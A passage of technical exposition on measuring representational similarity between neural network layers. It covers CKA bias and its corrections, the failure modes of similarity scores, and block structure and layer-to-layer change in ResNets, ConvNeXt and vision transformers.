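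Flattening also loses spatial information, though less obviously. The flattened matrix contains every activation, but a score that ignores rotation also ignores any reordering of the columns, including one that scrambles the grid. Williams and colleagues showed this by shuffling the positions in stacks of handwritten digits, using the same shuffle for every image. Measures based on flattening still treated the shuffled images as equivalent to the originals. These measures account for whether two images respond at the same position, but not for which positions are next to each other.

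A third layout avoids both losses by giving each position of each image its own row, leaving only the channels as columns. With 1,000 images, the same layer becomes a matrix of 784,000 rows and 8 columns. A rotation can then mix channels but cannot move anything across the grid. The part of the Procrustes calculation that takes the most computation at large N also needs only 1/784 as much as with flattening. Williams and colleagues found that this kind of measure stabilized with fewer images, whereas the flattened version was still rising even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

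The third layout requires that each position in one layer correspond to the same position in the other. This always holds for a layer's displacement, which compares the layer with itself before and after an ablation. It fails for a step across a pooling layer, where a 28×28 grid becomes 14×14. Williams and colleagues enlarged the smaller of two unequal grids by interpolation. Raghu and colleagues recommended flattening for any comparison between different layers, because their positions correspond to different patches of the image.

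## When a similarity score misleads

A CKA score of 0.9 between two layers can mean that both arrange the images in almost the same way. But two unrelated layers can also score 0.9 if the comparison uses too few images, and so can two layers that share one strong direction and little else. Scores can also be misleadingly low. Some of these problems have a standard correction, while others need a second measure or a closer look at the images.

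### Too few images for the number of units

Two activation matrices of independent random numbers should have a CKA of 0, but the usual formula gives a higher value. This happens because of the diagonal of each Gram matrix, which holds each image's dot product with itself. In a layer with P units, the diagonal entries grow in proportion to P. The other entries are sums of positive and negative products that partly cancel, so they grow only with √P. The Gram matrix of a very wide random layer is therefore close to a constant times the identity matrix, and any two such matrices are nearly the same up to scale.

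Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two random matrices with N images and P₁ and P₂ columns:

CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √((P₁² + (N + 1)P₁)(P₂² + (N + 1)P₂))

For equal widths this is P/(P + N + 1), which passes one half once the units outnumber the images. Applied to the layer sizes of the small digit network, the formula gives these scores for pure noise:

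| Pair of layers | Columns | Chance score, 1,000 images | Chance score, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution, first pooling | 6,272 and 1,568 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| First pooling, second convolution | 1,568 and 3,136 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Second convolution, second pooling | 3,136 and 784 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Second pooling, fully connected | 784 and 32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Fully connected, class scores | 32 and 10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

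With 1,000 images, the scores fall steadily with depth. A plot of them would suggest a network that changes its representation little at first and drastically at the end, even though no network produced them. Real layers usually have lower chance scores than these, because their columns are correlated and behave like fewer independent ones.

Ablation can also shift the chance score. Zeroing half the channels of the first convolution halves the number of active columns in that layer and in the pooling layer after it. With 1,000 images, this lowers the chance score between the two layers from 0.73 to 0.58, which alone can make the change between them look larger.

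Murphy and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They compared the layers of a ResNet-18 with brain scans of people who had looked at the same 720 images. Ordinary CKA rose through the layers, even when they shuffled the order of the images in the brain data, which destroys any real correspondence. For a second kind of recording, magnetoencephalography, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal.

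The bias also inflates real similarities. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) constructed pairs of representations with a known, partial similarity. They proved that, for a fixed number of images, the measured CKA tends to 1 as the width grows, even if the true value is 0.25.

More images help, but the number needed depends on the layer. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between whole models is stable on random subsets of 10,000 images. CKA with a kernel that emphasises close neighbours still varied slightly more with 30,000. A stable score can still be biased. The formula gives 0.997 with 10,000 images for two random matrices as wide as the flattened first layer of VGG, which has 3.2 million columns.

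### The unbiased estimator and shuffled baselines

The standard correction replaces HSIC, the quantity inside CKA, with an estimator whose expected value is 0 for independent data. Song and colleagues derived it, and Kornblith and colleagues adopted it in an updated version of their 2019 paper. Let K° and L° be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let k_i and l_i be the sums of their i-th rows. Then

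HSIC_u = [Σ K°_ij L°_ij + (Σ k_i)(Σ l_i) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2 Σ k_i l_i / (N − 2)] / (N(N − 3))

The first term compares the two tables without their diagonals. The other two terms handle the centring, and their divisors account for the missing entries. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in both its numerator and denominator.

In the example with two cats and two dogs, the three terms for K and L are 40, 26.67 and −40, which sum to 26.67. The same sum is 10.67 for K with itself and 138.67 for L with itself, so debiased CKA is 26.67/√(10.67 × 138.67) = 0.69, compared with 0.86 without debiasing. The difference is this large because there are only four images. Debiased CKA can be slightly negative, but it is still the cosine of an angle between two tables. Its arccosine therefore satisfies the triangle inequality, although it can exceed π/2.

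Murphy and colleagues tested debiased CKA by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 images by 1,024 columns with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. In the brain comparison, debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. For the unshuffled data, it showed a small similarity for the scans and none for the magnetic recordings.

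Most other measures have no such formula. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the chance score directly, by a procedure that works for any of them:

1. Compute the score s for the two layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that its images no longer match those of the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as the threshold τ, which marks the top 5%.
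4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.50, while a perfect score remains 1. In simulations with 128 to 4,096 images and 128 to 2,048 units, the calibrated scores of independent data stayed at zero, and calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. For linear CKA, the 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. The procedure assumes that the images are interchangeable, so if they come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling has to account for the groups.

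In the simulations, CKA needed the correction most, because its chance score grows roughly with the ratio of units to images. RSA's chance score stayed near zero at every width. Another measure is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours that two layers have in common. Its expected chance score is k/(N − 1) for N images, whatever the width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,000 images.

A shuffled baseline is easy to beat when comparing two layers of the same network, because one computes its output from the other, so they are almost never independent. For a curve across layers, calibration is useful because it removes a chance score that varies between pairs of layers.

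### One strong direction or one unusual image

Even with unlimited images, a small part of the representation can decide the score. In the eigenvalue form of CKA, each pair of principal components counts in proportion to the product of their variances, λ_i μ_j. Suppose that two layers each have 100 principal components over 1,000 images. In both layers, the first component has a variance of 100 and the other 99 have a variance of 1. The layers share the first component, and the rest are unrelated. Then

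CKA = (100 × 100) / (100² + 99 × 1²) = 10,000 / 10,099 = 0.99

The score is almost perfect even though about half the variance in each layer has no counterpart in the other. The cosine of the Procrustes angle, which uses singular values without squaring them, is 100/199 = 0.50. The mean canonical correlation, which ignores variance, is 1/100 = 0.01.

CKA can also understate how closely two layers are related. If one layer has variances of 100 and 1 along two directions and the next has variances of 1 and 100 along the same directions, their CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02, even though each layer is an exact linear function of the other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero while linear regression predicts one representation perfectly from the other.

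Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much this matters in BERT, a trained language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one at a time, starting with the weakest. For each similarity measure, they recorded how many components they had to delete before the layer was further from its original state than the same layer typically is between networks trained from different random starts. They also recorded how far a linear probe's accuracy had fallen by that point from its original 80% (guessing would give 50%).

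| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeded the yardstick | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Deleting components is a kind of ablation, so removing many weak directions from a convolutional layer could likewise do real damage while barely changing CKA.

CCA has the opposite weakness, because whitening magnifies the weakest directions. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that small perturbations can change the result when variances are very unequal. Ding and colleagues found that projection-weighted CCA rated layer 7 of one BERT model less similar to layer 7 of a retrained copy than to any other layer of its own model.

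A single image can have the same effect as a dominant component. Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that CKA between two identical representations falls almost to zero when one image is moved far enough away in one copy. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that the classes remain just as separable. As image k moves away, it creates a component that outweighs all the others, and CKA approaches roughly K_kk/‖K‖, where K is the Gram matrix of the unaltered copy. For 1,000 images spread evenly over 100 directions, this limit is √100/1,000 = 0.01. If the same image is an extreme outlier in both layers, CKA instead approaches 1, however the other 999 images are arranged.

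Davari and colleagues also altered several layers of a network to produce CKA values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's behavior. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, note that rescaling a channel can change a layer's similarity to other layers without changing the network's output. The next layer's weights can cancel the rescaling, but within its own layer, a ReLU channel made 100 times larger, for example, may dominate.

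These manipulations are deliberate, so they show that a score can mislead, but not how often it does. But outliers also occur in ordinary trained networks. In a 2022 paper on the origins of block structure (long runs of layers that score as nearly identical), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith reported that a few images can dominate CKA. A quick check is to find the images with the largest diagonal entries in the Gram matrix, leave them out and compute the score again.

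### Images that already resemble each other

Two photographs of a white bird against a blue sky are similar before any layer has processed them. Most layers, trained or not, keep them fairly close together. Every layer's similarity table therefore partly reflects the similarities among the raw images, which raises the score between any two layers.

Suppose two layers' centred similarity tables each equal the raw images' table plus a part of the layer's own. If these three parts are equally large and uncorrelated with one another, CKA between the layers is 0.5, even though what the two layers added is unrelated. Cui and colleagues showed in 2022 that the choice of images can determine the scores of early layers in this way. They proposed using regression to remove from each table whatever the input similarities predict, then comparing what remains.

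Shuffling does not correct for the similarity that two layers both inherit from the input. It breaks the match between the images in the two layers, which removes the inherited similarity from the shuffled score. The calibrated score therefore still includes that similarity as if it were genuine.

Similarity inherited from the pixels should count when measuring how much a layer has changed the representation of the images. It is misleading as evidence that two networks learned the same thing, or that an ablated layer still does its former job. An ablated layer can remain close to its intact version simply because both still reflect the pixels.

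### Searching for the best match

Comparisons between networks often score every pair of layers and report the highest score, a practice Khandait and Gerken also describe. The highest of many noisy scores is high even if no layers match. If 100 independent chance scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest will be about 0.05 above the mean on average. Scores for neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

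Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers each. The highest CKA score across layer pairs rose with the number of layers, and calibrating each layer pair separately did not fix this. They therefore include the search for the highest score in the baseline. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, search again, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima.

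Gröger and colleagues then re-examined the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on a common representation as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. Earlier evidence for it came from the best-matching layers of image and language models. Using 1,024 captioned images, they correlated each similarity score with the language model's ability across 204 pairs of image and language models. They used only 48 pairs for Procrustes, which takes more computation to calibrate.

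| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw scores | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The raw trend in debiased CKA suggests that correcting for width alone was not enough, because it left the search over layers uncorrected. All 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance, but the evidence that better models are more alike in their overall geometry largely disappeared. Better models did increasingly match in which items are neighbours, which Gröger and colleagues call the Aristotelian view, but they did not match in how far apart those neighbours are.

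A curve of the changes between successive layers involves no such search, because each layer has only one successor. The problem returns if someone picks the largest change, or the layer that an ablation altered most, and treats it as if it had been chosen in advance.

### Do scores track what networks do?

Ding and colleagues designed a set of tests for this question. They collected representations that differed in some known way and took the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. They then computed how far each of the others was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed. With a good measure, ranking the representations by distance should give a similar order to ranking them by difference in accuracy. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

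| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: random start and layer | Probe on a question-answering task | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: random start and deleted components | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-14: random start and layer | Probe on CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Not computed |
| ResNet-14: random start and layer | Probe on house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | Not computed |
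| ResNet-14: random start | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | Not computed |

Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes distance because it was never far behind the best measure, but their evidence for this comes mainly from language models. On convolutional networks, Procrustes and CKA reflected differences between layers about equally well, and neither predicted which networks would perform well on corrupted images. Projection-weighted CCA could not be used on these networks because their layers had more units than there were images.

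The ReSi benchmark (2024) correlated more than 20 similarity measures with differences in accuracy and in predictions, and the survey by Klabunde and colleagues reports that none was consistently best.

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether similarity measures can separate families of models. They used 35 vision models from six families, including ordinary convolutional networks, ConvNeXts and transformers, and 50 images from each ImageNet class. For each measure they computed d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity across families, divided by the typical spread of the similarity scores. RSA scored 3.95, soft matching (which pairs up individual units) 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and plain linear regression 2.02. Measures that could transform one representation more freely to fit another separated the families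 less well.

This ranking has limited relevance to changes between layers, because Wu and colleagues compared only the layer before the output. They also did not test CKA. They acknowledge that their test assumes models from the same family should be more alike, although different designs may arrive at similar representations.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) examines ImageNet models trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. For each pair of models, it compares the representations just before the final classifier, separating images on which both models predicted the same class from those on which they disagreed. On CKA, Procrustes and a measure of topology, the representations were more similar for the images on which the models disagreed, although disagreement should go with lower similarity.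 A measure based on the ten nearest neighbours gave slightly lower similarity for these images, but the difference was less than one neighbour.

The models disagreed partly because similar representations fed into different final classifiers. When the researchers replaced those classifiers with newly trained linear ones, the models agreed more often. The difference in classifiers does not explain why the images the models disagreed on had higher similarity scores, and the paper leaves that question open. Anyone repeating the comparison should use groups of equal size, because the similarity score expected by chance is higher for a smaller group.

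High similarity does not necessarily mean better performance either. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained networks on separately perturbed versions of the same data and compared the neighbourhoods in their representations. Similarity rose as the data became less noisy, but more similar networks did not necessarily perform better on new data.

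### Different measures answer different questions

One reply is that no single score could do well on all these tests. Kornblith and colleagues called measuring similarity an ill-defined problem because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should capture. In the example with 100 components, 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 are all correct because the scores measure different things. CKA measures agreement weighted towards the strongest directions, Procrustes the overlap after the best rotation, and mean CCA the share of directions in common. Ding and colleagues also expected correlations well below 1, since each of their tests covers only one kind of behaviour.

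The reply is convincing for dominant components and for rescaled channels, where a layer's geometry has the property that the score measures. It doesn't apply to a high score for random numbers or for the best of 10,000 comparisons, which is an error whatever the question. It also doesn't justify treating a geometric score as evidence about function, which needs its own test, such as a probe or model stitching (joining the first part of one network to the last part of another and measuring how well the hybrid works). *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with stitching and found CKA values harder to interpret because they have no intuitive meaning.

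### Reading a curve across layers

A published curve of CKA against depth is hard to judge without the number of images, the number of columns in each layer and the estimator. If the layers narrow with depth and the curve uses the ordinary estimator, part of the slope may be due to bias. Plotting the shuffled score for every pair of layers on the same axes shows how much of the slope is bias.

The height of the curve also needs a reference. A sensible one, used by Ding and colleagues, is the distance between the same layer in two networks trained from different random starts. A step or displacement smaller than that may still be meaningful, but calling it large would need some other justification.

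A sudden jump or a long flat stretch in CKA is worth rechecking, first without the most extreme images and then with a measure that weights directions differently, such as Procrustes, or one that uses only neighbours. If the pattern remains, it probably belongs to the representation as a whole. If it appears only in CKA, it may still be real but confined to one or two strong directions, and the claim should be limited accordingly.

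Small errors in CKA matter most where successive layers are nearly identical. A CKA of 0.98 corresponds to a step of 0.20 radians, and a CKA of 0.99 to a step of 0.14. An error of 0.01, which would be too small to see on most plots, can therefore shorten the measured step by almost a third.

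## Which layers change the representation and which preserve it

Researchers usually compare every layer of a network with every other and draw the scores as a heatmap. Both axes list the layers from input to output, and the colour of each cell gives the similarity, usually CKA, between the layer in its row and the layer in its column. The diagonal always scores 1, and the cells beside it compare neighbouring layers. Cells further out show how much the representation changes across several layers, and whether a late layer resembles an early one again.

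Here are invented scores for a network with five layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Layer 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Layer 3 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Layer 4 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Layer 5 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1 |

Layers 2, 3 and 4 score close to 1 with one another, so they would form a bright square on the diagonal of a plot. The representation changes most just before layer 2 and just after layer 4. If it changed by the same amount and in the same direction at every step, the colour would fade evenly away from the diagonal instead. A single layer that differed from the layers on both sides would appear as a dark stripe.

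Scores of 0.88 and 0.99 have similar colours on a heatmap, but in angular CKA the step into the square is more than three times as long as each step inside it.

A heatmap can also compare two networks, with the layers of one on each axis. The diagonal is then no longer 1 by definition, so a bright diagonal is evidence that layers in the same position have similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues used this idea in 2019 to test whether they could match the layers of separately trained networks. When they compared networks of different depths, the extra layers of the deeper network fitted in between the layers of the shallower one.

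They also used CKA heatmaps to find layers that barely change the representation. They repeated the layers of a plain convolutional network two, four or eight times and trained each version on CIFAR-10. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but the larger multiples reduced it. In the deepest version, the heatmap showed that more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. The accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through this network, which supports the heatmap's result without relying on CKA.

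### The checkerboard in residual networks

In the heatmap of a ResNet, however, bright and dark cells alternate like a checkerboard. Kornblith and colleagues found this pattern in a 62-layer ResNet, and Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found it in ResNets of many widths and depths. The pattern comes from the skip connections. The outputs recorded just after each addition resemble one another but not the outputs recorded inside the residual blocks.

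The formula for a residual block, y = F(x) + x, explains why. Suppose that F(x) is nonzero only in channels where x is zero. The similarity table of y is then the sum of the tables of x and F(x). If the table of F(x) is 0.3 times the size of the table of x, and the two have nothing in common, the scores are:

- x and y: 1/√(1 + 0.3²) = 0.96
- x and F(x): 0
- F(x) and y: 0.3/√(1 + 0.3²) = 0.29

The representation hardly changes from the block's input to its output, but inside the block it appears to change completely and then change back. Real blocks show the same pattern to a lesser degree. The length of a step in a ResNet therefore depends on where the experimenter records the activations, and steps from one block's output to the next are the easiest to interpret.

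Kornblith and colleagues found a simpler pattern when they plotted the outputs after the additions separately from those inside the blocks. Layers with same-sized feature maps were more similar to one another than to layers with larger or smaller maps, so large changes in the representation tend to occur where the resolution changes.

### Block structure in large networks

The networks in the 2020 study had three stages, and the number of channels doubled from each stage to the next. Nguyen and colleagues trained narrow networks with up to 164 layers and wider ones with up to ten times the standard number of channels. As the networks got deeper or wider, a large bright square appeared in the heatmap, mostly in the last two stages. They called this pattern "block structure." One such block can include many residual blocks.

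Whether block structure appears depends on the network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the design fixed and trained on fewer images, narrower and shallower networks also developed block structure. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, narrow networks showed it only when they had more than 164 layers. Skip connections are not necessary for block structure, since wide networks still developed it when trained without them. The researchers could not test this in very deep networks, which performed poorly without skip connections.

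Inside the block, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance in every layer. Since CKA gives most weight to strong components, it then reduces to roughly

CKA ≈ ⟨u₁, v₁⟩²

where u₁ and v₁ are the first principal components of the two layers over the images. Nguyen and colleagues found that this component stays almost the same from layer to layer, which produces the bright square. When they removed it from each layer's activations and computed CKA again, the square nearly disappeared. The same operation made little difference to the heatmaps of small networks, in which the first component accounts for only a small share of the variance.

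The component that persists through dozens of layers differed between networks with the same design and training data, although its persistence might suggest that it carries something important about the images. Two small networks trained from different random starts had similar representations in corresponding layers. Two large networks each had a block, and their representations showed some similarity outside the block but were highly dissimilar inside it.

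### The images behind the block

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant component to a small group of images. They projected each test image's representation onto the first principal component and found two clusters, with most projections small but some orders of magnitude larger than the median. The images with large projections were the same throughout the block, and they looked alike. In one 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 they had blue backgrounds, while in another trained from a different random initialization they had white ones. This explains why the component is stable within a network but varies between networks.

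The dominant images also produce unusually large activations in the block's layers. To check that the background was responsible, the researchers filled the whole frame with the colour of an image's top-left pixel. The resulting plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the original photographs, while plain white images had a much smaller effect. In the second network, white had the strong effect and blue did not. The component therefore reflects a real but very simple property of the images.

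The researchers then left the dominant images out of the comparison without changing the networks. Excluding the top 10% eliminated the block structure in all three 164-layer networks they examined. In one of them, excluding 1% was enough, which is 100 images in a test set of 10,000.

The heatmaps of large networks also differed considerably with the kernel used in CKA, until the researchers excluded the dominant images. Those of a small network looked much the same with every kernel. Linear CKA produced particularly strong blocks, but the other two kernels still separated dominant images from the rest, even though the cosine kernel ignores how large an image's activations are and the Gaussian kernel treats all distant images as about equally dissimilar.

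### Idle layers or a property of the measure?

Block structure suggests that a long run of layers does nothing. The best support comes from linear probes that Nguyen and colleagues trained on every layer. Probe accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without block structure, but improved little inside the block structure in networks that had it. They could also delete some of the residual blocks inside the block structure with little loss of accuracy.

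But the layers in the block still apply a nonlinear function to their inputs, since about the same proportion of ReLU outputs was nonzero inside the block as outside it. A layer could also rearrange the images within each class without affecting the probe's accuracy.

The bright square is weak evidence about most of the images, because linear CKA can stay near 1 even when the representations of all but the dominant images change from layer to layer. Both studies used the unbiased estimator, so the small-sample bias of ordinary CKA does not explain this. The size and brightness of the square seem largely due to the measure. The finding that some layers contribute little to classification is separate and rests on the probes and deletions. A more direct test would be to exclude the dominant images, measure the steps again, and see whether the layers that are easiest to delete still have the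 shortest steps.

Dominant images could also distort a comparison between an intact and an ablated network. If an ablation removed the channels that respond most strongly to blue backgrounds, the square might vanish from the heatmap even if the representations of most images barely changed. Conversely, CKA inside the square could stay high even if an ablation rearranged the representations of the ordinary images. Computing each network's heatmap with and without the same dominant images would distinguish these cases.

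### Smooth change in transformers, jumps in ConvNeXt

Mahaut and Baroni avoided the problem of dominant images by using information imbalance, in which an image with enormous activations counts no more than any other. They compared every layer of each model with three reference layers: an early, a middle and a late one. Three of the models were transformers: ViT, trained to classify images; DINOv2, trained without labels; and iGPT, trained to predict pixels. The fourth was a ConvNeXt with 350 million parameters, trained to classify images.

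The imbalance between two layers generally increased with the distance between them. This was clearest in DINOv2, where imbalance from the early and late layers rose in proportion to the number of layers in between. In ViT, the middle layers remained similar to the later ones. All the layers of iGPT were close together, with an imbalance of 0.15 or less. Long runs of similar layers can therefore appear even in a measure that ignores the size of activations, but this evidence comes mainly from transformers and does not show that the blocks in ResNets would also appear in such a measure.

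ConvNeXt followed the same broad trend but with irregular jumps. The imbalance from its middle layer was about 0.2 at layer 5, rose to 0.3 at layer 6, and fell below 0.2 at layer 7. To measure this roughness, Mahaut and Baroni calculated the standard deviation of the differences between consecutive values. Values that rise by equal steps have a roughness of zero. For example, the values 0.20, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.28 differ by 0.10, −0.12 and 0.10, which gives a roughness of about 0.10. ConvNeXt's roughness was always 0.1 or more, while that of the three transformers was below 0.05.

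ConvNeXt had the roughest curve at every sample size, which suggests that the jumps did not come from using too few images. Adding images made little difference at 10,000 and none by 100,000. Smaller ConvNeXts were even less regular, with drops in imbalance of up to 0.9. Their early and late layers resembled only their immediate neighbours, while their middle layers were similar across a wider span.

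Mahaut and Baroni attribute the jumps to specialisation. They trained linear probes to detect one ImageNet class at a time and followed each probe's accuracy through the layers. For many classes in ConvNeXt, accuracy rose and fell sharply, and it peaked at different layers for different classes. For "pizza", an extreme case, accuracy reached 100% early on, dropped to 50% for a few layers, and later returned to 100% several times. The roughness of this curve was 0.395, compared with 0.080 for "bloodhound" in iGPT.

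Individual curves of this kind are noisy because the probes were tested on a tenth of ImageNet's validation set, only about five photographs of each class. But this noise should affect all four models, and ConvNeXt still had many more rough curves than the others. In ConvNeXt, accuracy over all classes together rose much more smoothly, though the researchers tested it on other image sets.

Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the specialisation may come from convolution itself, because a convolutional filter can combine only nearby values from the layer before, while a transformer's attention mechanism can draw on the whole image at once. This explanation is incomplete, because two other convolutional networks they tested were markedly smoother than the original ConvNeXt. One was ConvNeXt V2, which has an extra normalisation step and learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The other was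 a ConvNeXt trained with the method used for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Both were still rougher than the DINO and ViT transformers, so architecture probably contributes, but training must matter as well. Mahaut and Baroni leave open whether the amount of data or the training objective makes the difference.

The checkerboard could also depend on where the outputs were recorded. ConvNeXt has skip connections, so alternating between outputs from inside and outside its residual blocks would produce similar jumps. A repeat of the experiment should record outputs at the same point in every block.

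### How training alters the profile

The broad layout of a heatmap forms early in training. In a 110-layer ResNet, Nguyen and colleagues found that the first principal component began to account for most of the variance after about 30 training steps. Some structure was visible in the heatmap after one epoch (one pass through the training images), and the overall pattern changed little after epoch 20 of 300. But the dominant images kept changing, and during the first half of training the representations in the block were very different from the final ones. Two heatmaps of the same network from different points in training can look almost identical even though the underlying representations differ.

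Block structure is also avoidable. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective whenever the first principal component of a layer accounted for more than 20% of its variance:

penalty = α × max(λ₁/Σ_i λ_i − 0.2, 0)

where λ_i is the variance along component i and α sets the strength of the penalty. This eliminated the block structure without reducing accuracy.

| Training images | Network | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy with the penalty |
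|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 164 layers, standard width | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers, standard width | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, ten times as wide | 80.3% | 81.4% |

A large network evidently does not need block structure to classify well. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret, because the penalty may have affected training in other ways. Several ordinary methods also reduced the block structure, including randomly changing the colours of the training images, using smaller batches, and starting from a network trained on other data. Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly varies how a residual block combines its parallel branches, eliminated block structure at every network size tested. The penalty, Shake-Shake and starting from a trained network also made the representations of separately trained networks more similar.

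Adversarial training has a different effect. It prepares a network for images that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake, by finding the most damaging small alteration δ of each training image x and adjusting the weights θ to reduce the error on it:

min over θ of the average of max over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), label)

In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same design. In the adversarially trained version of a wide 28-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the block structure almost disappeared, and distant layers were much more similar than in the ordinary version. The same happened in ResNet-50s trained on two subsets of ImageNet. Other similarity measures gave similar results, so the effect does not seem to be specific to CKA.

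The size of the permitted alteration mattered more than the width of the network. As Cianfarani and colleagues raised the limit from 2 to 16 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, the blocks faded and then vanished. Making the network eight times as wide brought back only a faint trace of them, and hardly any at the highest limit. The researchers conclude that adversarial training leaves the network with less spare capacity because it makes the task harder. This agrees with the finding that block structure appears in networks that are large for their training data. Cianfarani and colleagues also describe the layers as less specialised, though similarity scores alone cannot establish this.

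Early layers also settle sooner in training than later ones. Cianfarani and colleagues compared each layer at every epoch with the same layer at the end of training. The outputs of the first two of the network's three stages were close to their final state after ten of the 100 epochs, with or without adversarial training. Under adversarial training, the later layers sometimes changed abruptly from one epoch to the next, and they moved furthest from their earlier representations once the network had begun to overfit, improving on the training images but getting worse on new ones.

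*Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) computed CKA between each layer and its successor throughout training in VGGs, ResNets and fully connected networks. The scores were often uniformly high, so the lowest score in a curve did not always mark a distinct change in the representation.

Sciandra and colleagues mainly wanted to find the point at which a network stops extracting features and starts using them to classify. For each layer, they divided the variance within classes by the variance between classes and noted whether this ratio rose or fell after the first epoch. It tended to rise in early layers and fall in later ones. They placed the boundary between these two groups and found that they could replace everything after it with a small classifier and continue training without much loss of accuracy.

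In ResNets, the boundary coincided with the lowest similarity between successive layers, as measured by CKA. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the boundary averaged 7.4 over several runs, and CKA was lowest at layers 6 and 7. The match was less consistent in the other networks. In a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-100, CKA was low near the boundary but lowest at layer 4, before the boundary. Sciandra and colleagues attribute this to a gradual transition over several layers. They treated each residual block as one unit, so each step in a ResNet covered several layers, while each step in a VGG covered only one.

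## Plotting the change, with layers as points and with images as points

A heatmap shows how similar any two layers are, but it is a poor guide to whether the layers lead directly towards the labels, so researchers use two other kinds of plot. One draws each layer as a single point, so the network becomes a path from the pixels to the labels. The other draws each image as a point, with a separate map for each layer that shows which images group together at that depth. Both flatten data with thousands of dimensions, which can create patterns that are not in the data.

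### A network as a path on a sphere

In *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (2023), Lange, Kwok and colleagues revised their 2022 paper on networks as paths, using a less biased estimator and five training runs for each design. Their main measure is angular CKA, which treats each layer's similarity table as a point on a sphere.

The 2023 version leaves out the diagonal of the table and counts each pair of images once. With 1,000 images, that gives 499,500 numbers per layer and a sphere of 499,499 dimensions. The pixels and the labels are also points on this sphere. The labels are written as a matrix with one column per class, with a 1 in the correct column and 0 elsewhere. The unbiased estimator can be written as a dot product, which angles require, but Lange and colleagues believed it could not, so they chose this one. Its bias, however, shrinks quickly, in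 proportion to 1/N² for N images.

Let X and Y be two of these points, with an angle Ω between them. The shortest path from X to Y is the arc

P(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) X + sin(tΩ) Y] / sin Ω

where t runs from 0 to 1. The direction from X towards Y is

W = (Y − X cos Ω) / sin Ω

The angle between two steps is measured at the layer where they meet, between the direction back to the previous layer and the direction on to the next. An angle of 180° means the path goes straight on, 90° means it turns at a right angle, and 0° means it doubles back.

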